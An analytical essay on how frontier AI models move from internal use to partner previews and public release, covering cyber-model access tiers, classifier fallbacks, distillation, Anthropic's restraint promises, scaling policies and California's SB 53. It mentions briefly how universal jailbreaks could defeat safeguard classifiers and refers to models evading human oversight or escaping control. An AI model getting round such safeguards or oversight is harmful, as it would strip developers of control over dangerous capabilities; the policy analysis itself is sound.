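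The contrast with Glasswing was smaller than it looks from the numbers, because most of the thousands got existing models with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, much as Mythos Preview had. It was also a weaker model than Mythos Preview. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for the broad release of its current models, while Anthropic did not yet think the same of Mythos Preview. The companies' different approaches may therefore have reflected the models they had to safeguard more than a disagreement over principle.

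OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels of access and compares the models' responses at each. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to turn a published vulnerability into a working demonstration. With trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration for a test environment but won't try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders of critical infrastructure, will also try it on a live server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

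In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that includes offensive testing. The new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and the same model completed 2.0% on the Blue tier, where OpenAI switches off the external filters. Removing the filters made almost no difference because nearly all the refusals came from the model's training, so OpenAI needed a model with different weights to serve Red users.

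The completion rate mostly measures how rarely a model refuses requests, but GPT-5.6-Cyber also beat OpenAI's other models on tests of skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents that model's successor as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI's best cybersecurity model is therefore now one that it does not release to the public.

### Narrow or broad access

Supporters of narrow access point out that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, and that defenders need time. A flaw becomes more dangerous once many people can find it and remains so until everyone has installed the patch. A few partners who run the most widely used software can remove a lot of that danger before anyone else has the model. Giving the model to thousands of others would add to a queue of reports that maintainers already can't keep up with, and would increase the risk that someone leaks access.

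The case for broad access starts with the organisations left out. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing served about 200 organisations, roughly one in a thousand of them at best. Hospitals and small firms are attacked too, and they have fewer staff to make up for weaker tools. The backlog of unpatched flaws is mainly a problem for volunteers who maintain open-source code, while a company that repairs its own software may benefit immediately, as Claude Security's customers did.

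Ordinary safeguards can also stop defenders from using frontier models while they respond to an attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that this had happened to staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goller thought the Blue tier would solve the problem.

In a partner preview, the developer also chooses who gets early access. The original Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and early access gave them an advantage over competitors who had to wait. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* described OpenAI's scheme as direct competition for Glasswing that raised new questions about who gets to use the most powerful security AI. OpenAI had a commercial interest in calling its rival's approach too restrictive, and Sam Altman dismissed the promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Automatic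 identity checks make favouritism harder, but they are much better at establishing who someone is than what that person intends.

Narrow access seems easiest to justify while no other company sells a comparable model. That period may have been brief. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that recent tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, with one major test putting Mythos only narrowly ahead. But some published results came from the weaker early version of Mythos Preview that Epoch AI identified, and a test of that version would have understated Anthropic's lead.

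The two companies' access policies have since become more similar. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for providers of essential services, but OpenAI still reserves its strongest cyber models for vetted users. Anthropic now lets security professionals apply for three tiers of access instead of waiting for an invitation.

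Anthropic also shares the model's results without sharing the model. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot send the model their own requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user steer a model. This arrangement avoids much of the dispute over defensive use, but it does little for security testers, who need to steer the model towards an attack.

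### Did the preview make rivals hurry?

OpenAI's launches in the weeks after 7 April look like a response to Glasswing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber | 61 days before |
| 26 March | Anthropic confirms the leaked model | 12 days before |
| 14 April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | 7 days after |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 days after |
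| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | 30 days after |

The order of events does not show that one caused another. OpenAI had announced the February programme, including its route to more permissive models, before the public knew that Mythos Preview existed. Developing a new frontier model normally takes months, so OpenAI must have been well advanced with GPT-5.5 by 7 April. OpenAI said it had begun cybersecurity-specific safety training with GPT-5.2 and was preparing for more capable models over the following months. Frontier developers also release models so often that a launch will follow almost any announcement within a few weeks. Meta released Muse Spark in April too, for example, and that release can be explained without Glasswing.

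Glasswing may still have affected when and how OpenAI presented its cyber models, though there is little reason to think OpenAI built them because of it. A variant like GPT-5.4-Cyber takes much less work than a new model, and OpenAI had known about Mythos since the leak, 19 days before it introduced the variant. It could have brought the announcement forward or enlarged the programme. Showing that it did would require evidence such as an internal schedule that changed after 26 March, or testimony from people who set the dates.

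### GPT-4 in Bing and in India

Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview on their own systems. A partner can also put an unannounced model into a public product, as Microsoft did with GPT-4.

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine, with a chat function, on 7 February 2023. It said the system ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name the model. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March. The same day, Microsoft published *Confirmed: the new Bing runs on OpenAI's GPT-4* (2023), saying that users had been trying an early version of the model for five weeks.

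Some people in India may have used GPT-4 even earlier. The New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Kokotajlo said some OpenAI staff believed this version contained GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

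By the definitions used so far, Microsoft was a preview partner because it used GPT-4 for its own business before general availability. But Bing's users were members of the public, and they had some of the model's capabilities five weeks before OpenAI announced it. Users in India had them at least ten weeks before, although the model produced only a small share of the results there and probably changed very little for them. Dating the advance by OpenAI's announcement misses all of this use, and so does relying on users to notice a new model.

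Claude Security similarly lets customers benefit from a restricted model inside an unrestricted product. But its users get a list of flaws and fixes, while Bing users could lead the model into almost any conversation. Bing therefore gave users much more of the underlying capability.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one model, on 9 June 2026. The main difference between them was the classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests to Fable 5. If the classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The rate varies with the user's work, and a virologist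 may trigger the fallback far more often than a novelist.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find weaknesses. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. The separation between the two products therefore depends on the classifiers, and a published jailbreak would give the public many of the capabilities of Mythos 5 without Anthropic deciding to release them.

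A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It now called its own robust enough. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic had earlier stressed the difficulty of making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, diverting even most harmless questions about biology. Still, only Anthropic could judge whether it had met the condition it had set.

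Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that removed the biology restrictions but kept the cybersecurity ones. The date when "the model" became available therefore depends on which version is meant.

| Capability | First known users outside Anthropic | Ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in one's own software | Preview customers, by 26 March | Business customers through Claude Security, from 21 August |
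| Exploiting flaws | Preview customers, by 26 March | Opus 4.8 answers instead |
| General programming and office work | Early customers of Fable 5, before 9 June | Fable 5, from 9 June |
| Advanced biology | Selected researchers, planned for after 9 June | Opus 4.8 answers most requests |
| Building cutting-edge AI | None known | Fable 5 gives weaker answers |

The first two rows start with Mythos Preview and the others with its successor, which Anthropic described as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases.

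Dating the advance separately for each capability fits the facts better than dating it all from the first partner's access or from the public release, though it leaves the model without a single date. In cybersecurity, the advance began with the first partner, because from then on somebody outside Anthropic could do something new. The partners' terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and the gains in programming came later. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Dating the whole advance from the public version would leave out exploitation, which that version blocks.

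The last row bears most directly on the frontier. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the two models, Fable 5 degrades its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic's own staff use their models for that work. If the restriction works, customers get help with almost everything except the activity that would most help a rival catch up. Determined researchers may well get around it by splitting their work into ordinary programming tasks, which are hard to tell apart from anyone else's.

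### What general availability adds

The first addition is mass use. The Glasswing partners were skilled, but they worked on one kind of problem, which Anthropic had chosen. Ordinary customers bring problems that the developer did not think of, but they need to be able to afford the model. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a job that used a million of each cost $60, compared with $150 on Mythos Preview. For a customer who could pay only the lower price, the price cut did as much to advance capability in use as permission to use the model did.

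A shortage of computing capacity can limit how much people use a model even after its general release. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could serve, so it planned to include the model in its subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge separately for it until it had enough capacity.

The second thing general release adds is revenue, which pays for the hardware used to train later models. A preview can also earn money, but 200 organisations working partly on credits cannot replace the revenue from a mass market. If a release brings in money that the company could not have raised from investors, the extra computing power it buys adds to research capacity. Some of this effect comes before the release, however, because investors also provide money in expectation of sales.

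General availability also lets anyone measure the model in full, which outsiders could not do with Mythos Preview. Customers can use independent scores to check a developer's claims, and rivals can use them to see how far behind they are and at which tasks. A rival may speed up if the gap is large or decide it can wait if the gap is small, so measurement by itself has no fixed effect on the pace of development.

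### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many requests, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only enough access to the stronger model, not its weights or training data, and general availability makes that access easy to buy.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when it is used to build a competing model.

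People disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. Each side has an interest in its own version, since the American official's supports stricter controls and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit. A good test would be whether the gap widens when American companies block distillation effectively, but they may never know how much they have missed.

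If the official is right, a developer loses much of its lead when it makes a model generally available. A model trained on another's answers will usually be somewhat worse at the same tasks, so distillation helps other developers catch up but doesn't directly advance the frontier. It can do so indirectly if a follower saves enough time to do original work, or if the leader hurries because its lead is shrinking. Anthropic also worries that the copier may release the new model without safeguards.

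When Fable 5's classifiers flag an attempt at distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, so a rival could still learn from its answers but would be copying an older generation. It is often hard to identify distillation from a single request, because a copier's question about algebra looks like a student's. Patterns across many requests reveal more, which is partly why Anthropic now keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days.

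### What open weights change

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls. It can no longer see users' requests or route risky ones to a weaker model, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. A rival can also build its own model directly from the weights, without having to imitate the original model's answers.

Both companies planned their cyber programmes with such models in mind. In February, OpenAI expected that many providers would soon offer cyber-capable models, some with open weights. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. A partner preview gives defenders time only until that happens.

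Open models have usually trailed the best hosted ones, as GLM-5.2 did by about ten points in June, so a newly released open model is seldom the most capable yet, but it can still give people new abilities. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of OpenAI's sensitive security requests because it refused nearly all the rest. A much weaker model that refuses nothing could be more useful for those tasks. For someone whom no company would vet and who wants help that every hosted model refuses, the frontier is the best open model they can afford to run.

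## How companies have worded promises of restraint

The verb in a promise of restraint largely determines the stage at which a developer can break it. A developer that promises only not to release a model beyond the frontier can use such a model internally for years without breaking its promise, but a developer that promises not to train one can break its promise before anyone has used the model. Anthropic and its staff have used several such verbs since 2022, and people who relied on their statements have judged the same conduct in opposite ways.

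### The first Claude

According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to put safety research with it ahead of "public deployments". By 8 March 2023, when Anthropic published this account, it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

Outsiders had been using the model for some months by then. In *Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic says it had tested the model privately with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo over "the past few months". Quoting TechCrunch, beSpacific's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports an earlier closed beta in late 2022.

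| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude |
| Late 2022 | Closed beta |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Following months | Partners test Claude |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens the new Bing, which runs on an early GPT-4 |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes its account of the delay |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude, and OpenAI announces GPT-4 |

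Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later put the delay at "roughly six months" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Whether that figure fits depends on which start and end dates are used. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* that the company finished the model in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, which would put Anthropic's own launch six or seven months after the model was finished. Counting from spring instead, the closed beta came about six months later and the launch roughly ten.

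Amodei said at the Council that Anthropic delayed the release because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He gave the same reasons on a podcast in February 2026, according to NDTV. He gave these explanations after the race had begun, when they reflected well on the company, but Anthropic did not invent the motive later. In March 2023 it had already written that it did not generally publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and a race started anyway. By Perrigo's dates, the public got its first chatbot of this kind about three months later than it might have.

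Only public access could have broken a policy of avoiding "public deployments". The policy was meant to keep use internal, and it arguably allowed closed tests with partners. Yet in the same essay Anthropic described code models that made AI researchers more productive as the start of a feedback loop in AI progress. The company had therefore noticed that internal use could advance the frontier by adding to research capacity, but its restraint applied to publication, demonstrations and deployment.

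A forum reader of the essay, in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, took the remark about a smaller gap to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of any public model. It probably wasn't, since Bing's users had been talking to an early GPT-4 for a month, although Anthropic may not have known that. When Claude launched on 14 March, businesses had to request access and ordinary people could use it through partners' products such as Quora's app Poe, so it was not quite generally available.

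### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". On LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, readers objected that the company had led them to expect it would not release such a model. Most of the evidence for this appeared in the thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*.

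Two people reported what Amodei had told them in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give outsiders only "second-best models" and wait for somebody else to release a better one before catching up. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

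Anthropic staff remembered it differently. One researcher, who had studied the company's strategy before joining, never thought it had ruled out advancing the state of the art. The researcher described the strategy as "more amorphous", something like thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. The researcher later said these were general thoughts about strategy, not commitments, and attributed the rumour to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Other participants thought the safety community had heard what it wanted to hear. They found it implausible that a company with billions of dollars in investment would agree to stay behind its competitors.

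The little published evidence on this consists of the 2023 essay, which contains no promise about future launches, and some interviews. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic should not race ahead or try to build models "way bigger" than other organisations were building, but should work with models reasonably close to the state of the art. A leaked investor presentation is evidence against such restraint, because in it Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The remaining evidence is recollection. Moskovitz's original message is no longer online, though other people have quoted it, and Gwern wrote about the 2022 conversation some sixteen months later, after reading Moskovitz's version.

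The two accounts are still hard to dismiss as wishful thinking. They come from quite different people and agree on the main point, and Gwern's is specific about what Anthropic would build and what it would release. The staff accounts are weaker evidence against a private assurance than they seem, because employees may not know what the chief executive told an investor. Amodei probably described a real policy of restraint in 2022, and some listeners took it for a promise, but nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic as an organisation bound itself to that policy.

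Critics also complained that Anthropic had not been candid. If people supported or joined Anthropic because they believed it had promised to stay behind the frontier, it benefited from that belief, and critics could find no occasion on which the company had corrected it. Staff pointed to the first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, under which Anthropic would scale up its models as fast as its safety measures allowed. Critics replied that the text was equally consistent with staying behind the frontier, so readers who already believed in the promise had no reason to think it had lapsed.

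### Train, launch and release

Whether Claude 3 Opus broke the supposed promise depends partly on how one measures the model. In its announcement, Anthropic compared Opus mostly with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo, and one contributor to the thread found that a version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark with results for both. Another tested the models on 267 word puzzles from the New York Times, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. But Opus appeared to lead on graduate-level science questions, and Perrigo calls it the most capable public system of its time by some measures. One participant had argued from the benchmarks that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it for a day's work, this person still thought so, but now believed it did "at least a little".

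Whether a model breaks a promise of restraint depends as much on the verb in the promise as on the measurement. The table applies three versions of the promise to three models. The last column is hypothetical, since nobody suggests that Anthropic was still making any of these promises in 2026.

| Promise | First Claude, 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Mythos Preview, before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
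| Not to train a model beyond the frontier | Possibly broken | Unclear, since rivals' unreleased models were secret | Probably broken |
| Not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch | Kept | Depends on "meaningfully" | Depends on whether Project Glasswing was a launch |
| To release only second-best models | Kept | Broken on some tests, kept on others | Depends on whether partner access is release |

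Gwern used the same distinction to reconcile the private assurance with the investor presentation, arguing that a company can train the best model, sell only the second-best and still be too far ahead for newcomers to catch. Anyone who spends billions to compete risks seeing the leader cut its prices or release the improvements it has held back. A critic in the thread doubted that investors would put in billions on those terms. But if Gwern's reading is right, the promise restrained much less than its admirers supposed, because a company could keep it while building the world's strongest model and using it to build the next one.

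### From promises to a scaling policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy replaced these informal assurances with a written text, but summaries of it differ on what it restricts. Perrigo described it in 2024 as a pledge not to *release* models above certain capability levels without adequate safety measures. That October, Anthropic summarised it as a commitment not to *train or deploy* them without such measures, which would bind the company several stages earlier.

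Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others do not.

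Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, leaves the appendix on competitors almost unchanged. That appendix contains what remains of the old restraint. Two of the appendix's three commitments involve delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI R&D.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
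- If there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can.

Under the third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safety measure if the cost is comparable, but will not necessarily delay anything.

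The first of these almost reverses the second-best policy, under which, as Gwern remembered it, Anthropic would not sell its most capable model. The appendix assumes that Anthropic may be the sole leader and specifies what it would then owe the world. It also applies earlier, because a delay in development would affect a model before anyone outside the company had used it.

The conditions make the first commitment unlikely to apply, however. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated R&D, which probably satisfies the first half of the condition. The second half requires clear evidence about what competitors will soon build, and Anthropic can't see inside their companies. The case for a safe lead weakened further when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days. Under the second commitment, a single careless competitor releases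 Anthropic from the duty to match the others. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Since April it has also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to do so.

Anthropic does not promise in the policy not to advance the frontier. If it relies on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead at a high level of industry-wide risk, its reports must discuss any benefits "of advancing frontier capabilities". Under the July version, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much, keeping the overall pace constant, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. By the usual counterfactual test, however, its models would be advancing the frontier a great deal in that case.

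### Public and internal models in risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. These reports commit the company to disclosure rather than restraint, but their scope shows which stages it considers important. A report must cover every "publicly deployed" model, but it covers an "internally deployed" model only under further conditions, which Anthropic has rewritten since February.

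| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | All, at publication | All, at a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication |
| Internal models | Those that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond its public models | Those that Anthropic determines could pose misalignment or automated R&D risks well beyond models in an earlier report |
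| Internal models always included | Any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research | The same |
| Between reports, internal models | Published discussion within 30 days of the determination | Published analysis within 30 days of the determination |

In both versions, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model meets the conditions, not when staff begin using it. If a company takes two months to decide, it has three months from first use to publish. The July wording also drops weapons risks as a reason for covering an internal model. That is defensible because a company's own staff are unlikely to build biological weapons, though someone who stole the model might.

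The rule for internal models has had some effect. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report discusses two internal models, one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The public therefore learned that Anthropic had a stronger model than any on sale, but not when its staff had started using it.

### The February report and Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of the rules took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) and staff gained access to an early Mythos Preview. The report did not assess the new model. Its argument about the risk from automated R&D covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*.

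Critics argued that the report should have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held the 24-hour review because it saw large gains during training, and it later judged the model's overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Some also found it suspicious that the dates coincided.

Anthropic has a fair defence based on the wording. The rule applied once the company had *determined* that an internal model could pose significant additional risks, and it may not have determined that on the first day. A risk that is higher than before but still very low may not be "significant" either. Mythos Preview became famous for the danger posed by its skill at cyberattacks, but the thresholds that counted concerned biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated R&D. A company trying to keep the model out of the report could also have waited until the 25th. The defence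 would fail if staff had immediately used the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but there is no public evidence that they did.

A related complaint is that Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks too late. The discussion appeared on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. That met the 30-day limit only if Anthropic made its determination on or after 8 March, and it has not said when it did. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post that examines the rules closely, says it is unclear whether Anthropic met the limit and that the company would probably claim it had.

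The post makes a stronger case about the release to partners. When Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of the risks, with no 30-day allowance. It had released Mythos Preview to "a small set of external customers" by 26 March. If that was public deployment, the discussion published on 7 April was at least twelve days late. The post concludes that Anthropic probably did break this rule.

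In replies to the post, collected in *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, people disagreed about whether a few dozen selected customers are "the public", which in ordinary English they are not. But one commenter thought Anthropic had treated the April release to partners as meeting the requirement, and if so, it is hard to see why the earlier release to customers would not meet it too. Another pointed out that if partner access isn't public deployment, the policy has no rule for it, because its rules cover only internal and public models.

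Anthropic's October 2024 version did provide for this stage. It distinguished general access from internal use, safety testing and use by "sufficiently trusted users", and allowed different safeguards for each. Version 3.0 has only two categories for disclosure. Anthropic adopted it a few weeks before Project Glasswing, which required a third.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered either complaint publicly. It was more forthcoming in 2024. Its page of policy updates, last revised in May 2026, still lists shortfalls it found in its own compliance that year, including evaluations finished three days late. In May, after the Mythos dispute, it revised its rules for updates between reports, and in July it added the coverage date. Under the July rules, a report published on 24 February could have described the company as of 23 February, so it would clearly have been allowed to omit Mythos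 Preview. Anthropic says it added the date because thorough reports are hard to write if they must include last-minute developments. Neither revision adds a category for partners.

Anthropic later corrected the February report because it had not considered the risk from human feedback platforms, where contractors had been using its models and people rate answers to help with training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". In a separate incident, a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work for several weeks. Contractors are neither the public nor quite the company's own staff, so a report organised around those two groups can easily miss them.

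### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

The 2023 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, defined deployment to cover ways of releasing a technology for external impact, which include partner previews but not internal use. In April 2025, OpenAI extended the framework to significant agents that substantially raise the capability frontier, even if only its own staff use them.

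The same version requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" capability level, and during development too for a model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but not GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that wording the duty would have begun much earlier for Astra. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer *released* a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's purely internal use of such a system would not trigger that clause, and OpenAI would seldom know about it.

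Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "critical capability levels" for the points at which a model could do severe harm. The February 2025 version required a governance body to approve the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before a model at such a level reached general availability. A long partner preview could have come before that approval. In September 2025 the company described the review as coming before "external launches", which may or may not include previews, and extended it to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced skill in machine-learning research. All three companies revise these texts often, so the 2025 wordings may not describe OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's current rules.

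### The stages that each wording leaves out

The three companies' policies have moved in the same direction. The earliest wordings dealt mainly with release, and the later ones also cover internal use when a model could automate research or act on its own. They leave the decisive judgement to the company, through words such as "significant", "large-scale" and "we determine". This lets the company use good sense in unforeseen cases, but it also means an outsider can rarely show that the company has broken its word.

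| Wording | Earliest stage that can trigger or break it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 account of the first Claude | General availability | Internal use and closed tests |
| The second-best policy, as Gwern recalls it | Partner preview, if that counts as release | Training and internal use |
| Anthropic's risk reports, version 3.4 | Internal use, once Anthropic makes a determination | Partner previews, unless they count as public |
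| Anthropic's appendix on competitors | Development | Every stage, if a competitor is close behind |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Development at Critical level, otherwise deployment | Internal use of High-level models other than significant agents |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Large-scale internal use for the research levels, otherwise external launch | Small-scale internal use, and perhaps previews |

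A developer could comply with every current policy while its staff used an unreleased model to build a stronger one. At most, it would have to publish an analysis, argue that the risks were acceptable or add safeguards, and it could then continue without slowing down.

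## How laws define the moment of deployment

In California, a developer that lets only its own staff use a model has not legally "deployed" it, even if its staff use the model to build a stronger one. Legislatures must define deployment more exactly than companies do, because a court may have to apply the definition to a developer that disputes it. Under the American state laws, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outsider use the model for work. The EU AI Act relies on older terms from product regulation, and it is still unclear whether those terms cover a model that stays inside the company.

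### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines deployment as making "a frontier model available to a third party" for that party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment.

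This definition puts the start of deployment between external testing and the partner preview. A preview for a single bank counts as deployment, even if the bank doesn't pay and the public doesn't know it has access.

The exemption depends on the purpose of access, which people can describe in different ways, as Anthropic did for the early customers of Mythos Preview. If the primary purpose was testing, Anthropic had not yet deployed the model under California's law. If the primary purpose was to help customers harden their code, then, assuming the model is above the compute threshold, Anthropic had deployed it and owed the public a transparency report by 26 March, before the system card came out. The exemption's wording most naturally refers to the developer's own purpose in giving access, which outsiders can't easily check.

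SB 53 requires a developer to publish the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the report can appear on the same day as the model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, but large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

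Large developers also have duties that begin before deployment. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

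The public doesn't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of internal models. The bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of that requirement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Confidentiality keeps the details from rivals, but it also means the public must rely on a state office to notice problems.

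SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so an internal model that doubled the pace of its developer's research would matter under these provisions only if it also made one of those incidents foreseeable.

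### New York's two definitions

New York's law originally set the moment of deployment much earlier. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). A developer's own use therefore counted as deployment, except when it was for training or developing the model, for evaluation, or for complying with the law.

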